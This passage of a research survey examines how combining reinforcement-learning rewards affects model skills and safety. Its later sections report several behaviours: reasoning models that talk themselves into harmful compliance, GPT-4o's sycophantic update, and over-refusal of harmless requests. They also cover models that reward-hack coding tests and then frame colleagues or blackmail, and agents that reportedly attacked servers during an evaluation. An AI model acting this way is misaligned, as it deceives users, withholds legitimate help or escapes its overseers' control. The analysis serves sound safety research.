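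| Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Compared with training on one task, mixing lowered each mathematics score by about one point, which is within the margin of error, and raised the chat scores by 2.8 and 6.7 points. The model trained only on mathematics still has the best mathematics scores, although the paper claims in one place that the combined models beat the single-task ones on all four tests.

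The chat gain is harder to attribute to mixing, because more chat data could have produced the same gain without any mathematics. The chat-only run used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, while the mixed run used 50,000 chat prompts and 100,000 mathematics problems for up to 15,000 steps.

The run that trained on chat and then on mathematics is more informative, because its second stage added no chat prompts. AlpacaEval still rose by 9.1 points and Arena-Hard by 11.9. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this is because both tests include some mathematics and programming questions. That would also explain why training on mathematics alone raised Arena-Hard by 7.1 points. This gain is well outside the margin of error, although the paper describes the result as showing no transfer. However, the team kept the checkpoint from each combined run with the highest average reward across both kinds of task,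 which favours checkpoints that are still good at chat.

Chat training, however, harmed mathematics. Alone, it lowered MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. After mathematics training, it lowered the score from 58.7% to 33.3%, which is below where the policy started. Replies also grew longer during chat training because the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length. The model trained only on chat scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.5 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so some of its chat gains may reflect a style that AI judges score highly.

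In these runs, training on a preference reward made the model worse at mathematics unless it also trained on mathematics at the same time or afterwards. All the runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the best way to combine the rewards could differ for other models.

### Do images and text help each other?

Kimi Team report that Kimi K2.5 scored higher on three text-only tests after visual reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, and from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2, which asks questions about long documents. They attribute the gains to better calibration on questions that resemble visual tasks, such as counting or reading text from a picture.

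These figures compare the model before and after visual training, without a text-only run of equal length, so the gains can't be credited to the images. The visual tasks included science problems, and practice on written science problems might have helped GPQA just as much. The gains are also small, since 2.1 points on GPQA-Diamond is about four of its 198 questions. Still, training on images did no visible harm to these text skills. Kimi Team then organized the later training by ability, such as reasoning or coding, and gave each ability both text and image tasks.

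There is also some evidence that text training helps with images. Before reinforcement learning, Kimi Team fine-tuned K2.5 on text alone, including examples that handle images through Python code. This was enough for visual reinforcement learning to work, and adding visual examples gave much worse results in preliminary experiments. The team suspects this was because they lacked good visual examples. They also note that K2.5 had already learned from text and images together in pretraining, so the same approach might fail with a model that hadn't.

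Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, kept images out of the reinforcement learning altogether. They trained a language model on written mathematics problems, recorded how its weights changed, and merged part of that change into the language layers of a vision-language model:

$$W = V + \lambda\big[(B - V) + \hat\Delta\big]$$

$V$ stands for the vision-language model's weights, $B$ for the language model's weights before reinforcement learning, and $W$ for the merged weights. The factor $\lambda$ is 0.05. The last term, $\hat\Delta$, is a simplified version of the change that reinforcement learning made. For each weight matrix, it keeps only the strongest direction of change and scales it up to the size of the whole change.

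The merged Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 75.0% to 81.0% on MathVista and from 54.8% to 59.7% on MMStar, a more general visual test. Across three models and five benchmarks, 14 of 15 scores rose, although the other two models gained less. Merging the complete change raised MathVista only to 76.7%, so some of the changes made by reinforcement learning seem to be useful only in the model that was trained with it.

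The term $B - V$ also moves the merged model slightly towards the original language model, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain. Four of the five benchmarks test mathematics with pictures, which fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning more easily than perception. Merging weights also doesn't test whether text and image rewards would interfere in a single training run.

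*Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (Kim, Takida and colleagues, 2026) tested such a run on two models that can produce both images and text, LaViDa-O and MMaDA-Parallel. Given a question about a picture, the model first edits the picture, for example by drawing an arrow on it, and then reasons in words. The image reward uses CLIP to measure how closely the edited picture matches a reference. The text reward is based on whether the answer is correct and whether the text follows the required format.

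The table gives the average accuracy over six visual benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | LaViDa-O | MMaDA-Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised training) | 33.2 | 23.3 |
| Image only | 37.3 | 23.4 |
| Text only | 42.1 | 24.8 |
| Both, applied to all tokens | 41.2 | 24.2 |
| Both, each applied to its own tokens | 45.8 | 25.5 |

When both rewards were applied to every token, the models did slightly worse than with the text reward alone. Combining the rewards helped only when the image reward was applied to the image tokens and the text reward to the text tokens. Kim and colleagues explain that a shared reward lets a correct answer reinforce unrelated changes to the image, and a good image reinforce unrelated changes to the text.

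For MMaDA-Parallel, the lead over text-only training is 0.7 points. For LaViDa-O, single benchmarks strongly affect the averages. The image-only version scored 3.6% on V\*Bench, a test of small visual details, while the text-only version scored 36.1%. Without that benchmark, the image-only average would be 44.1, just above the text-only average of 43.3. Another benchmark, CVBench, accounts for almost three quarters of the difference between the two ways of applying both rewards. All six benchmarks use pictures, so the study doesn't show how image rewards affect a model's ability with text.

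### Training one domain at a time

Developers can train a model on many skills by mixing the tasks in every batch or by training on them in sequence. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA models trained in sequence, starting from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. NVIDIA chose a sequence partly for speed. A program checks a mathematics answer almost instantly, but testing one batch of generated code took almost 20 minutes, or seven after the team ran the tests alongside other work. In a mixed batch, training on the mathematics would have to wait for the code tests to finish. Separate stages also let the developers choose the length limit, learning rate and other settings for each domain.

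After supervised fine-tuning, the training stages were RLHF, precise instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order. Moving from general to specialized skills was meant to keep later general training from overwriting the specialized ones. The table shows scores after each stage for the 8-billion-parameter version, which can either reason first or answer immediately. The team tested it without reasoning on IFEval and with reasoning on everything else.

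| Test | Supervised | RLHF | Instructions | Mathematics | Code | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
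| MMLU-Pro | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.7 |

Scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, rose by 14.4 points in total. Surprisingly, 10.5 of those points came from RLHF, which used no mathematics or competitive programming prompts. Wang and colleagues explain that RLHF made the model's reasoning less wordy and repetitive, so it could do more within the 64,000-token limit. During RLHF, the limit was 12,000 tokens, and the reward model usually gave unfinished answers a low score.

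By contrast, Lanchantin and colleagues' model lost 12 points on MATH-500 after training on a preference reward. The two RLHF stages differ in several ways that could explain this. Wang and colleagues removed mathematics prompts from theirs after early experiments in which including them lowered AIME 2025 scores by two points. Their reward model had 72 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, and their setup favoured shorter answers, whereas Athene's bias led to longer ones. Their policy had also already learned to write long chains of reasoning, so it had more to gain from being concise. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which of them preserved mathematical performance.

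### A different order for the next model

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the training stages in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. Their model has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token. The sequence starts with instruction following, followed by a joint stage for several domains, distillation, RLHF, long documents, competitive programming and finally software engineering.

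Yang and colleagues moved instruction-following training ahead of RLHF because the new RLHF stage hardly affected the model's ability to follow instructions. In this stage, a judge compared pairs of answers and wrote out its reasoning instead of giving each answer a single score. Training on strict instructions still made the model less helpful in general, but RLHF could repair that afterward. The team had tried the same order with the first Nemotron-Cascade and got much worse results. They conclude that the best order depends on how the model behaves and which domains interfere with each other.

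The joint stage mixed multiple-choice science questions (55%), tool use (30%) and answers in a fixed format (15%) for about 70 steps. The team combined these tasks because they saw no loss on any benchmark, and because the answers are similar in length and take about equally long to check. However, adding other domains to the long-document stage lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks, so the team trained that stage on long documents alone.

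Even with a carefully chosen order, some scores slipped as the number of training environments grew. The distillation stage was meant to recover them. For each domain, the team took the checkpoint with the best score so far and used it as a teacher. The policy writes an answer, and each token $y_t$ gets its own advantage:

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

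If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the policy gives it 30%, the advantage is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the advantage is −0.69. A separate advantage for each token is much more detailed feedback than GRPO's single advantage for the whole answer.

In 52 steps, distillation raised the score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2 from 71.5 to 85.5 and the score on creative writing from 40.6 to 71.0. Starting from the same model, RLHF took 160 steps to reach 80.7 on hard prompts and 71.2 on creative writing. This comparison favors distillation because the 52 steps don't include the RLHF used to train one of the teachers. Distillation's advantage was smaller in mathematics, where it raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25.

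Yang and colleagues give only a few scores from individual stages, but in one case an early skill lasted through the later stages. On IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, the model scored 83.1% after the first stage and 82.9% at the end.

### Why the schedules are hard to compare

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a larger model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning on many verifiable environments together, then on software engineering, and finally with RLHF. NVIDIA expanded the range of environments mainly to improve multi-step tool use.

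The table compares this model with Nemotron-Cascade 2 and the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, using the figures that Yang and colleagues give.

| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | Nemotron-Cascade 2 (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 |
| IFBench | 71.5 | 72.6 | 82.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.3 | 83.7 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8 | 60.5 | 50.2 |

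Nemotron-Cascade 2 is ahead on mathematics, competitive programming and instruction following, while Nemotron 3 Super is ahead on knowledge and software engineering. These differences can't be credited to the schedules, because Nemotron 3 Super also has four times as many parameters and different pretraining, which probably explains much of its lead in knowledge. Nano is a closer match for Nemotron-Cascade 2 because both started from the same pretrained model, but their supervised training differed and included answers from different teacher models.

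The first Nemotron-Cascade is even harder to compare because it started from another company's base model. Its SWE-bench figures also come from a setup with fixed steps for finding and repairing a bug, whereas the newer figures come from an agent that chooses its own steps. A fair test would start from the same supervised model and use the same data and amount of computation for each schedule. Lanchantin and colleagues came closer to this on a small scale. They found that training on both tasks together gave better mathematics scores, while training on chat before mathematics gave better chat scores.

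### Losing the ability to follow instructions

The largest loss in Nemotron-Cascade's table is the 20.7-point drop on IFEval after RLHF. Wang and colleagues give two explanations. Many RLHF prompts resembled the test's prompts, so training changed how the model responded to that kind of request. The reward model also gave higher scores for qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. For example, it might score a fuller summary higher even when it exceeds the requested word limit.

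The next stage raised IFEval to 90.4%, but at first it had the opposite problem. Its checker ignored the quality of the answers, and early versions of this stage made them less helpful. For the model that can answer with or without reasoning, the solution was to train on instructions only without reasoning. For the version that always reasons first, the team combined the two rewards with a gate:

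$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat r_{\text{pref}}) & \text{if the answer follows all the instructions} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat r_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference reward, normalized within the group, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. An answer that follows the instructions gets 1.73 if its preference reward is one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it is one below.

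This gate reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's IFEval score rose from 45.5% to 83.3%, while its Arena-Hard score fell from 89.9 to 86.3 and never fully recovered. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried RLHF both with and without reasoning. Using both slightly improved some benchmark scores but harmed instruction following so much that they couldn't fully restore it, so they used RLHF only with reasoning.

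### Less varied output

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more predictable. Researchers often measure this with the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. When entropy is very low, the rollouts for a prompt become nearly identical and usually get the same reward, so the policy has little left to learn from.

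In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, entropy fell sharply with both GRPO and online DPO, although the answers stayed about the same length. An entropy bonus didn't reliably prevent this. Entropy fell less when they trained on chat with the reward model, and they suggest this is because a graded score improves gradually, while a right-or-wrong reward doesn't. Adding a chat reward might therefore help preserve variety, but they don't report entropy for the mixed run. Entropy per token is also only an indirect measure of whether finished answers differ in content.

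Entropy also depends on the prompts. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards raise entropy when the prompts are broad, and they suggest why random rewards can lower it when the prompts are narrow. The policy produces its most likely answers most often, so those answers receive most of the rewards even when the rewards are random, and training makes them more likely still. If this is right, low entropy after training on a narrow set of problems doesn't prove that the policy learned anything from the reward.

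Wang and colleagues saw entropy fall and reasoning become shorter during the instruction-following stage, which slightly lowered some reasoning scores. Training on mathematics and code, with more random sampling, then brought entropy back to a normal level. This was one reason they put those stages after instruction following.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised training?

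Neural networks that learn tasks in sequence often lose earlier skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Most scores in Nemotron-Cascade's table drop little, if at all, in the later stages, and Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is less prone to forgetting for several reasons.

In supervised training, examples of an old task disappear once the developer moves to a new dataset, and the model learns to copy the new text word for word. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers, so it keeps producing old behaviours and retains those that are still rewarded. The reward also doesn't require any particular wording, so the policy can solve a new task in a familiar way. Clay and colleagues describe a related constraint, which is that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty mostly redistributes probability among answers the model could already give.

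Wang and colleagues add two reasons specific to their setup. Their rewards largely agree, since avoiding needless repetition helps in almost every domain, and they kept the prompts for different domains separate. A KL penalty can't explain their results because they didn't use one.

The argument about old behaviours has a gap, because a policy revisits them only if the new prompts call for them. If a training stage contains only programming problems, the policy gets no reward for still being able to write a letter of condolence. Training on code may not weaken that skill because the two tasks have little in common, but in that case the choice of tasks protects it rather than reinforcement learning.

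Lanchantin and colleagues' results also show that a model can forget badly during online training. When chat training followed mathematics training, the policy lost 25 points on MATH-500, even though it learned from its own answers throughout. The argument that rewards must agree can explain this loss, because the chat reward apparently moved the policy away from what mathematics requires. The argument also fits the drop on IFEval.

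Wang and colleagues didn't train a matching model with supervised stages, so their scores can't show that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Direct comparisons give mixed results. In the caption experiment by Ye and colleagues, only supervised training clearly harmed general vision skills. But among the models Laskar and colleagues trained on ToolACE, the GRPO versions did worse than the supervised ones on a different set of tool calls.

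The developers of Nemotron-Cascade have become more cautious. Yang and colleagues write that a good training order greatly reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it, and they added a small KL penalty to the RLHF stage to protect other skills. When they picked the strongest checkpoint in each domain as a teacher for distillation, the one for mathematics came from before any reinforcement learning.

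## What do mixed rewards do to safety?

A model learns to refuse dangerous requests during training, so later training can weaken that habit, just as training on chat can weaken its mathematical ability. Researchers already knew that supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples can do this. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RLVR does too.

The study compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters before and after training on mathematics or code with a right-or-wrong reward. For contrast, it included OpenThinker and s1.1, two 32-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on written reasoning. The models answered 1,418 unsafe prompts from five collections, on subjects such as hate speech and physical danger. One classifier labeled each answer as harmful or harmless, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

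On average, RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points and left the grade almost unchanged (−0.02). Supervised training raised the share by 24.8 points and the grade by 0.83.

The RLVR models improved on average, but on I-BeaverTails, the largest collection, four of the six gave more harmful answers than before RLVR, by 0.6 to 5.8 points. The overall improvement came from the other two, which started from a mathematics model that already gave harmful answers to 63% of these prompts. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the table shows the percentage of harmful answers on three collections and the percentage of AIME 2024 problems solved.

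| Model | I-BeaverTails | Physical safety | Q-Harm | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9 | 16 | 10 | 13.3 |
| RLVR | 15.7 | 14 | 12 | 16.7 |
| OpenThinker (supervised) | 27.5 | 35 | 33 | 60.0 |
| s1.1 (supervised) | 50.3 | 29 | 45 | 53.3 |

RLVR did much less damage than supervised training, but the rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to be sampling noise. The RLVR model also learned much less, solving only one more of the 30 AIME problems than its starting model. A model that barely changes in mathematics will probably not change much in safety either. The title claims too much, because a fair test would compare the two methods at equal gains in capability.

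### Two conditions for keeping a model safe

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect RLVR to be safe. They treat each answer as following one of a finite number of paths, where path $r$ has a probability $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a probability $s(r)$ of being safe. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales. The share of safe answers then changes by

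$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where both the covariance and the average are over the reference model's answers. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are safe and $\beta$ is 1. If only the unsafe answers earn the reward, their weight grows by a factor of 2.7 and the safe share falls to 27%.

The argument depends on a KL penalty and a reward that is largely unrelated to unsafe behaviour. Cho and colleagues' runs barely meet the first condition. They set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the larger ones. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the best policy would favour a path that always succeeds over one that always fails by a factor of $e^{1000}$, so the penalty would barely constrain the policy. Stopping the training early probably did more than the penalty to keep the models close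 to where they started.

The theory also treats each prompt separately. A mathematics checker never scores the answer to a request for a weapon, so in theory that answer should stay the same. But the same weights produce all the answers, so a change that helps with mathematics can affect the others. The results for OpenThinker and s1.1 show that supervised training on mathematics can harm safety, which wouldn't happen if prompts were separate.

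Current recipes often don't meet the first condition either. Nemotron-Cascade used no KL penalty, and its successor used a small one only in the RLHF stage. The second condition is plausible for arithmetic but less so for agents, because the quickest way to finish a task may be to do something the agent has no permission to do.

### Models that talk themselves into complying

Yong and Bach (2025) report much worse results in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They tested reasoning models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The reasoning models complied with 60% to 95% of the requests, while the models they were trained from complied with fewer than 5%. Developers had trained the reasoning models only on harmless material such as mathematics, code and puzzles, and some had used only reinforcement learning, according to Yong and Bach.

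In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, the model first produced an excuse. Asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. The models could still recognise harmful requests, and classified 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked them to.

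Both studies found that supervised training made s1.1 models less safe. They disagree about reinforcement learning, but their tests differ. Yong and Bach set a strict threshold for a harmful answer, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. One of their examples of pure reinforcement learning, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, also started from a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning, so the damage may predate the reinforcement learning. The evidence against RLVR is therefore weaker than the headline range suggests, but it still makes a safety test necessary after every RLVR run.

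The repair took only 50 examples of safe reasoning in the one case tested. With these added to its training data, the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned about as well as before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known safety failure from mixing rewards occurred in a popular product, GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

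OpenAI trains its chat models with many reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The sycophantic GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

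Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and a new signal and a second change each favour flattery by 0.6 points. The honest reply stays ahead when developers test either change alone, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points and training reinforces it. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or a run without the new signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

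OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it. That trial counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures, so it partly measured what the training had rewarded, and a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to pass. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when its metrics look good.

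### Rewarding safety directly

Developers can also give safety its own reward. DeepMind's 2022 dialogue agent Sparrow had a preference reward model and a separate rule model, which estimated whether a reply broke any of 23 rules, such as a ban on threats. People who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time. Safe RLHF (2023) trained a cost model on human judgments of harm and used an adaptive multiplier on the cost to keep its average below a limit.

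OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) needed far fewer human labels. An AI judge checks whether short statements about a reply are true, such as that it apologizes briefly or that it lectures the user. The developers add a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts to a helpfulness reward model's score. The weights depend on the request, so a polite refusal gains points when the request is harmful and loses them when it isn't. The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

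A newer kind of judge reads the developer's written policy and grades the reply against it. Developers can then change the policy without collecting new labels. The judge's weaknesses remain, though, and the model being trained could presumably manipulate this judge as the Llama model manipulated its judge in the reasoning-judge study.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A reward for safety alone is easy to exploit, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. "How do I kill a Python process?" is an ordinary programming question, but a model may refuse it because of the word "kill", which developers call over-refusal. A model that refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests and 40 of 100 harmless ones is worse for most purposes than one that refuses 97 and 2, so neither rate alone is enough to judge a model. Cho and colleagues report only harmful answers, so their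 results don't show whether their models became more or less willing to answer harmless questions.

The simplest remedy is a reward that requires both safety and helpfulness. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), a safety verifier labels whether each final answer is safe and whether it is a refusal. The reward is 1 only if the answer is safe and, when the request deserves an answer, not a refusal.

The choice of harmless prompts also affects how often a model refuses needlessly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models learn to associate refusal with harmless parts of harmful requests. For example, "inject", "drop" and "execute" appear both in requests for attacks on databases and in everyday database work. Adding general harmless examples to the safety training of a Llama 2 model sharply increased needless refusals. Harmless examples built around the trigger words kept those refusals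 much lower and still made the model safer. These experiments used supervised training, but the choice of prompts should matter in reinforcement learning too, since GRPO can't teach a model to answer a kind of question that is missing from its training prompts.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses two opposing rewards within one rollout, one for exploring a harmful line of thought in the reasoning and one for ending with a safe answer. The idea is that a model can better judge whether to refuse an ambiguous request if it has considered the worst reading. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way refused fewer harmless requests than a wide range of other models, without becoming less safe. This result required rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer.

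Safety training may also reduce capability. *Safety Tax* (2025), by Huang, Hu and colleagues, found that training reasoning models to be safe made them worse at reasoning. Later results suggest that the loss depends on the method. Yong and Bach's 50 examples had little effect on reasoning, perhaps because they showed the model how to think about a harmful request instead of teaching it to refuse at once. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of gpt-oss-120b, to follow a written constitution. Its scores on GPQA and on following instructions dropped after the first stage of training, on invented documents about the constitution, but recovered almost completely during reinforcement learning on constitution questions, mathematics, code and chat.

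### When another reward pulls the other way

Khursheed and colleagues then tested whether the model would keep following the constitution when rewarded for breaking it. The constitution had five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had earlier graded answers against them. In the new training, a different judge rewarded the model for fully answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while the model still had to refuse the same requests in plain form.

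Without constitution training, gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of new rewritten requests at the start and 82% after 60 steps. With constitution training, the rate was 60% after 60 steps, but by step 120 it was almost as high as without the training. When the team kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

This is a direct test of mixing a reward that favours safety with one that opposes it, and the safety reward only slowed the damage. The constitution judge never scored the rewritten harmful requests, so the most harmful answers still had the highest advantages within those groups of rollouts. A safety reward on one set of prompts can't be relied on to cancel a bad reward on another. The rule against harm had little to do with the slower start, because a model that Khursheed and colleagues had trained on a constitution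 without that rule resisted about as long.

Constitution training did change how the model reasoned, apparently by teaching it to look for exceptions to its rules. In 92% of its harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't cover the request, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The figure was 34% for the model without constitution training, which more often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve.

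Real developers wouldn't knowingly reward harmful answers, but they do reward hacks by accident. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on coding tasks open to reward hacking. The share of impossible programming tasks that gpt-oss-20b "solved" by cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The models with constitution training also learned to cheat, and mixing in the constitution reward didn't reduce the cheating.

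### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also become less trustworthy in general. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant exploiting its grader, such as by filling a thank-you note with words like "grateful" because the grader counts them. The models went on to exploit graders in new tasks, and some also became misaligned in unrelated ways. But the training was supervised, so the models copied hacks someone else had written instead of discovering them through reward.

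MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then reported the same effect from reinforcement learning. Models that learned to hack the company's coding environments later sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious actors. Outsiders couldn't check this directly because the models and environments are private.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models on programming problems with three built-in loopholes. The models learned about the loopholes either from the prompt, which included a request not to use them, or from about 70,000 invented documents.

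It was easy to produce hacking but hard to produce wider misalignment. The overall misalignment score, which is the average rate of misaligned behaviour over six tests, reached 12.8% in the worst run that relied on the documents alone, with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Most of that came from one test, in which the model can frame a human colleague for a legal violation to expand its own role. It did so in 65% of attempts, while its rate of misaligned behaviour on the other five tests averaged about 2%. The largest gpt-oss model hardly changed when it learned the loopholes from the prompt. Some control models, trained the same way but without the loopholes, also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

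In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the clearest effect in an open model. They trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that only a hack could pass them. After 24 steps, the model hacked nearly every time. It also behaved worse in simulated conversations and in tests that offered a chance to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models trained on a version without loopholes didn't get worse in this way.

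Jose and Stastny prevented most of the spread by changing the training prompt to say that hacking was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but it scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to. A plausible explanation is that a model learns that it is a rule-breaker when it cheats against instructions, but learns only a technique when it has permission. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the same method, so it may not work on every model.

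Putting the permission into the model's general knowledge instead of the prompt backfired. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as useful for finding faults. Its answers then favoured hacking in every test of its beliefs, yet after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than the model without those documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without them. A model's answers about a behaviour are evidently a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

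Reinforcement learning can turn reward hacking into wider misconduct, but not reliably. Training on more varied coding tasks, with no hints about the hacks, has produced models that cheat often but otherwise behave normally. Nearly all the evidence comes from programming. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which provides a small test environment where the model can edit its own tests, leaves open whether hacking spreads beyond code. OpenAI and the evaluation group METR have reported that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's servers during an evaluation in July 2026. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards that conflict with a model's rules could be one factor in such incidents.

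### Safety with tools and images

A tool-use reward that seems harmless can conflict with safety, as it did when models were trained to search. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and properly formatted. After training, the models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test.

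However, when Yang and colleagues prompted the models to search before they could refuse, the safety of the search queries was up to 69% lower than for the same models without search training. Even without this prompt, the trained Llama model sent harmful queries in 57% of cases. The original models tended to turn a question about money laundering into a search for its legal consequences. The reward trained the search models to look up what the user had asked, which is the best way to answer factual questions. Success and safety were therefore related, so the second condition in Cho and colleagues' argument was not met. Safety fell more with GRPO than with PPO.

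To restore the model's safety, Yang and colleagues found a direction in its internal activations that separates harmful searches from safe ones, and added a penalty for queries that moved towards the harmful end. Within 200 steps, safety returned to its original level without a loss of accuracy. The method used 0.3% more computation. An AI judge that wasn't used in the penalty confirmed the improvement. Over a longer run, a policy might still learn to send harmful queries that this internal measure doesn't detect.

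For images, the available evidence is about tool use, not rewards. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models on harmful requests with pictures, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question asking how to do this. Each model answered once directly and once with tools for zooming, labelling objects, reading text and running code. Every model refused less often with tools. The average rate of failing to refuse rose from 32.3% to 38.0%, and the increases ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. For Kimi K2.5, whose training combined image and tool rewards, the rate rose from 39.4% to 42.1%.

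The content of the tool results seems to matter little, because a fake zoom that returned the original picture had almost the same effect as a real one. Takehi and colleagues suspect that the tool results distract the model from the harmful request. In support of this, repeating the request and the picture just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6%. They also found more failures after more tool calls, but that is weaker evidence, since a model that is going to refuse doesn't need to keep calling tools.

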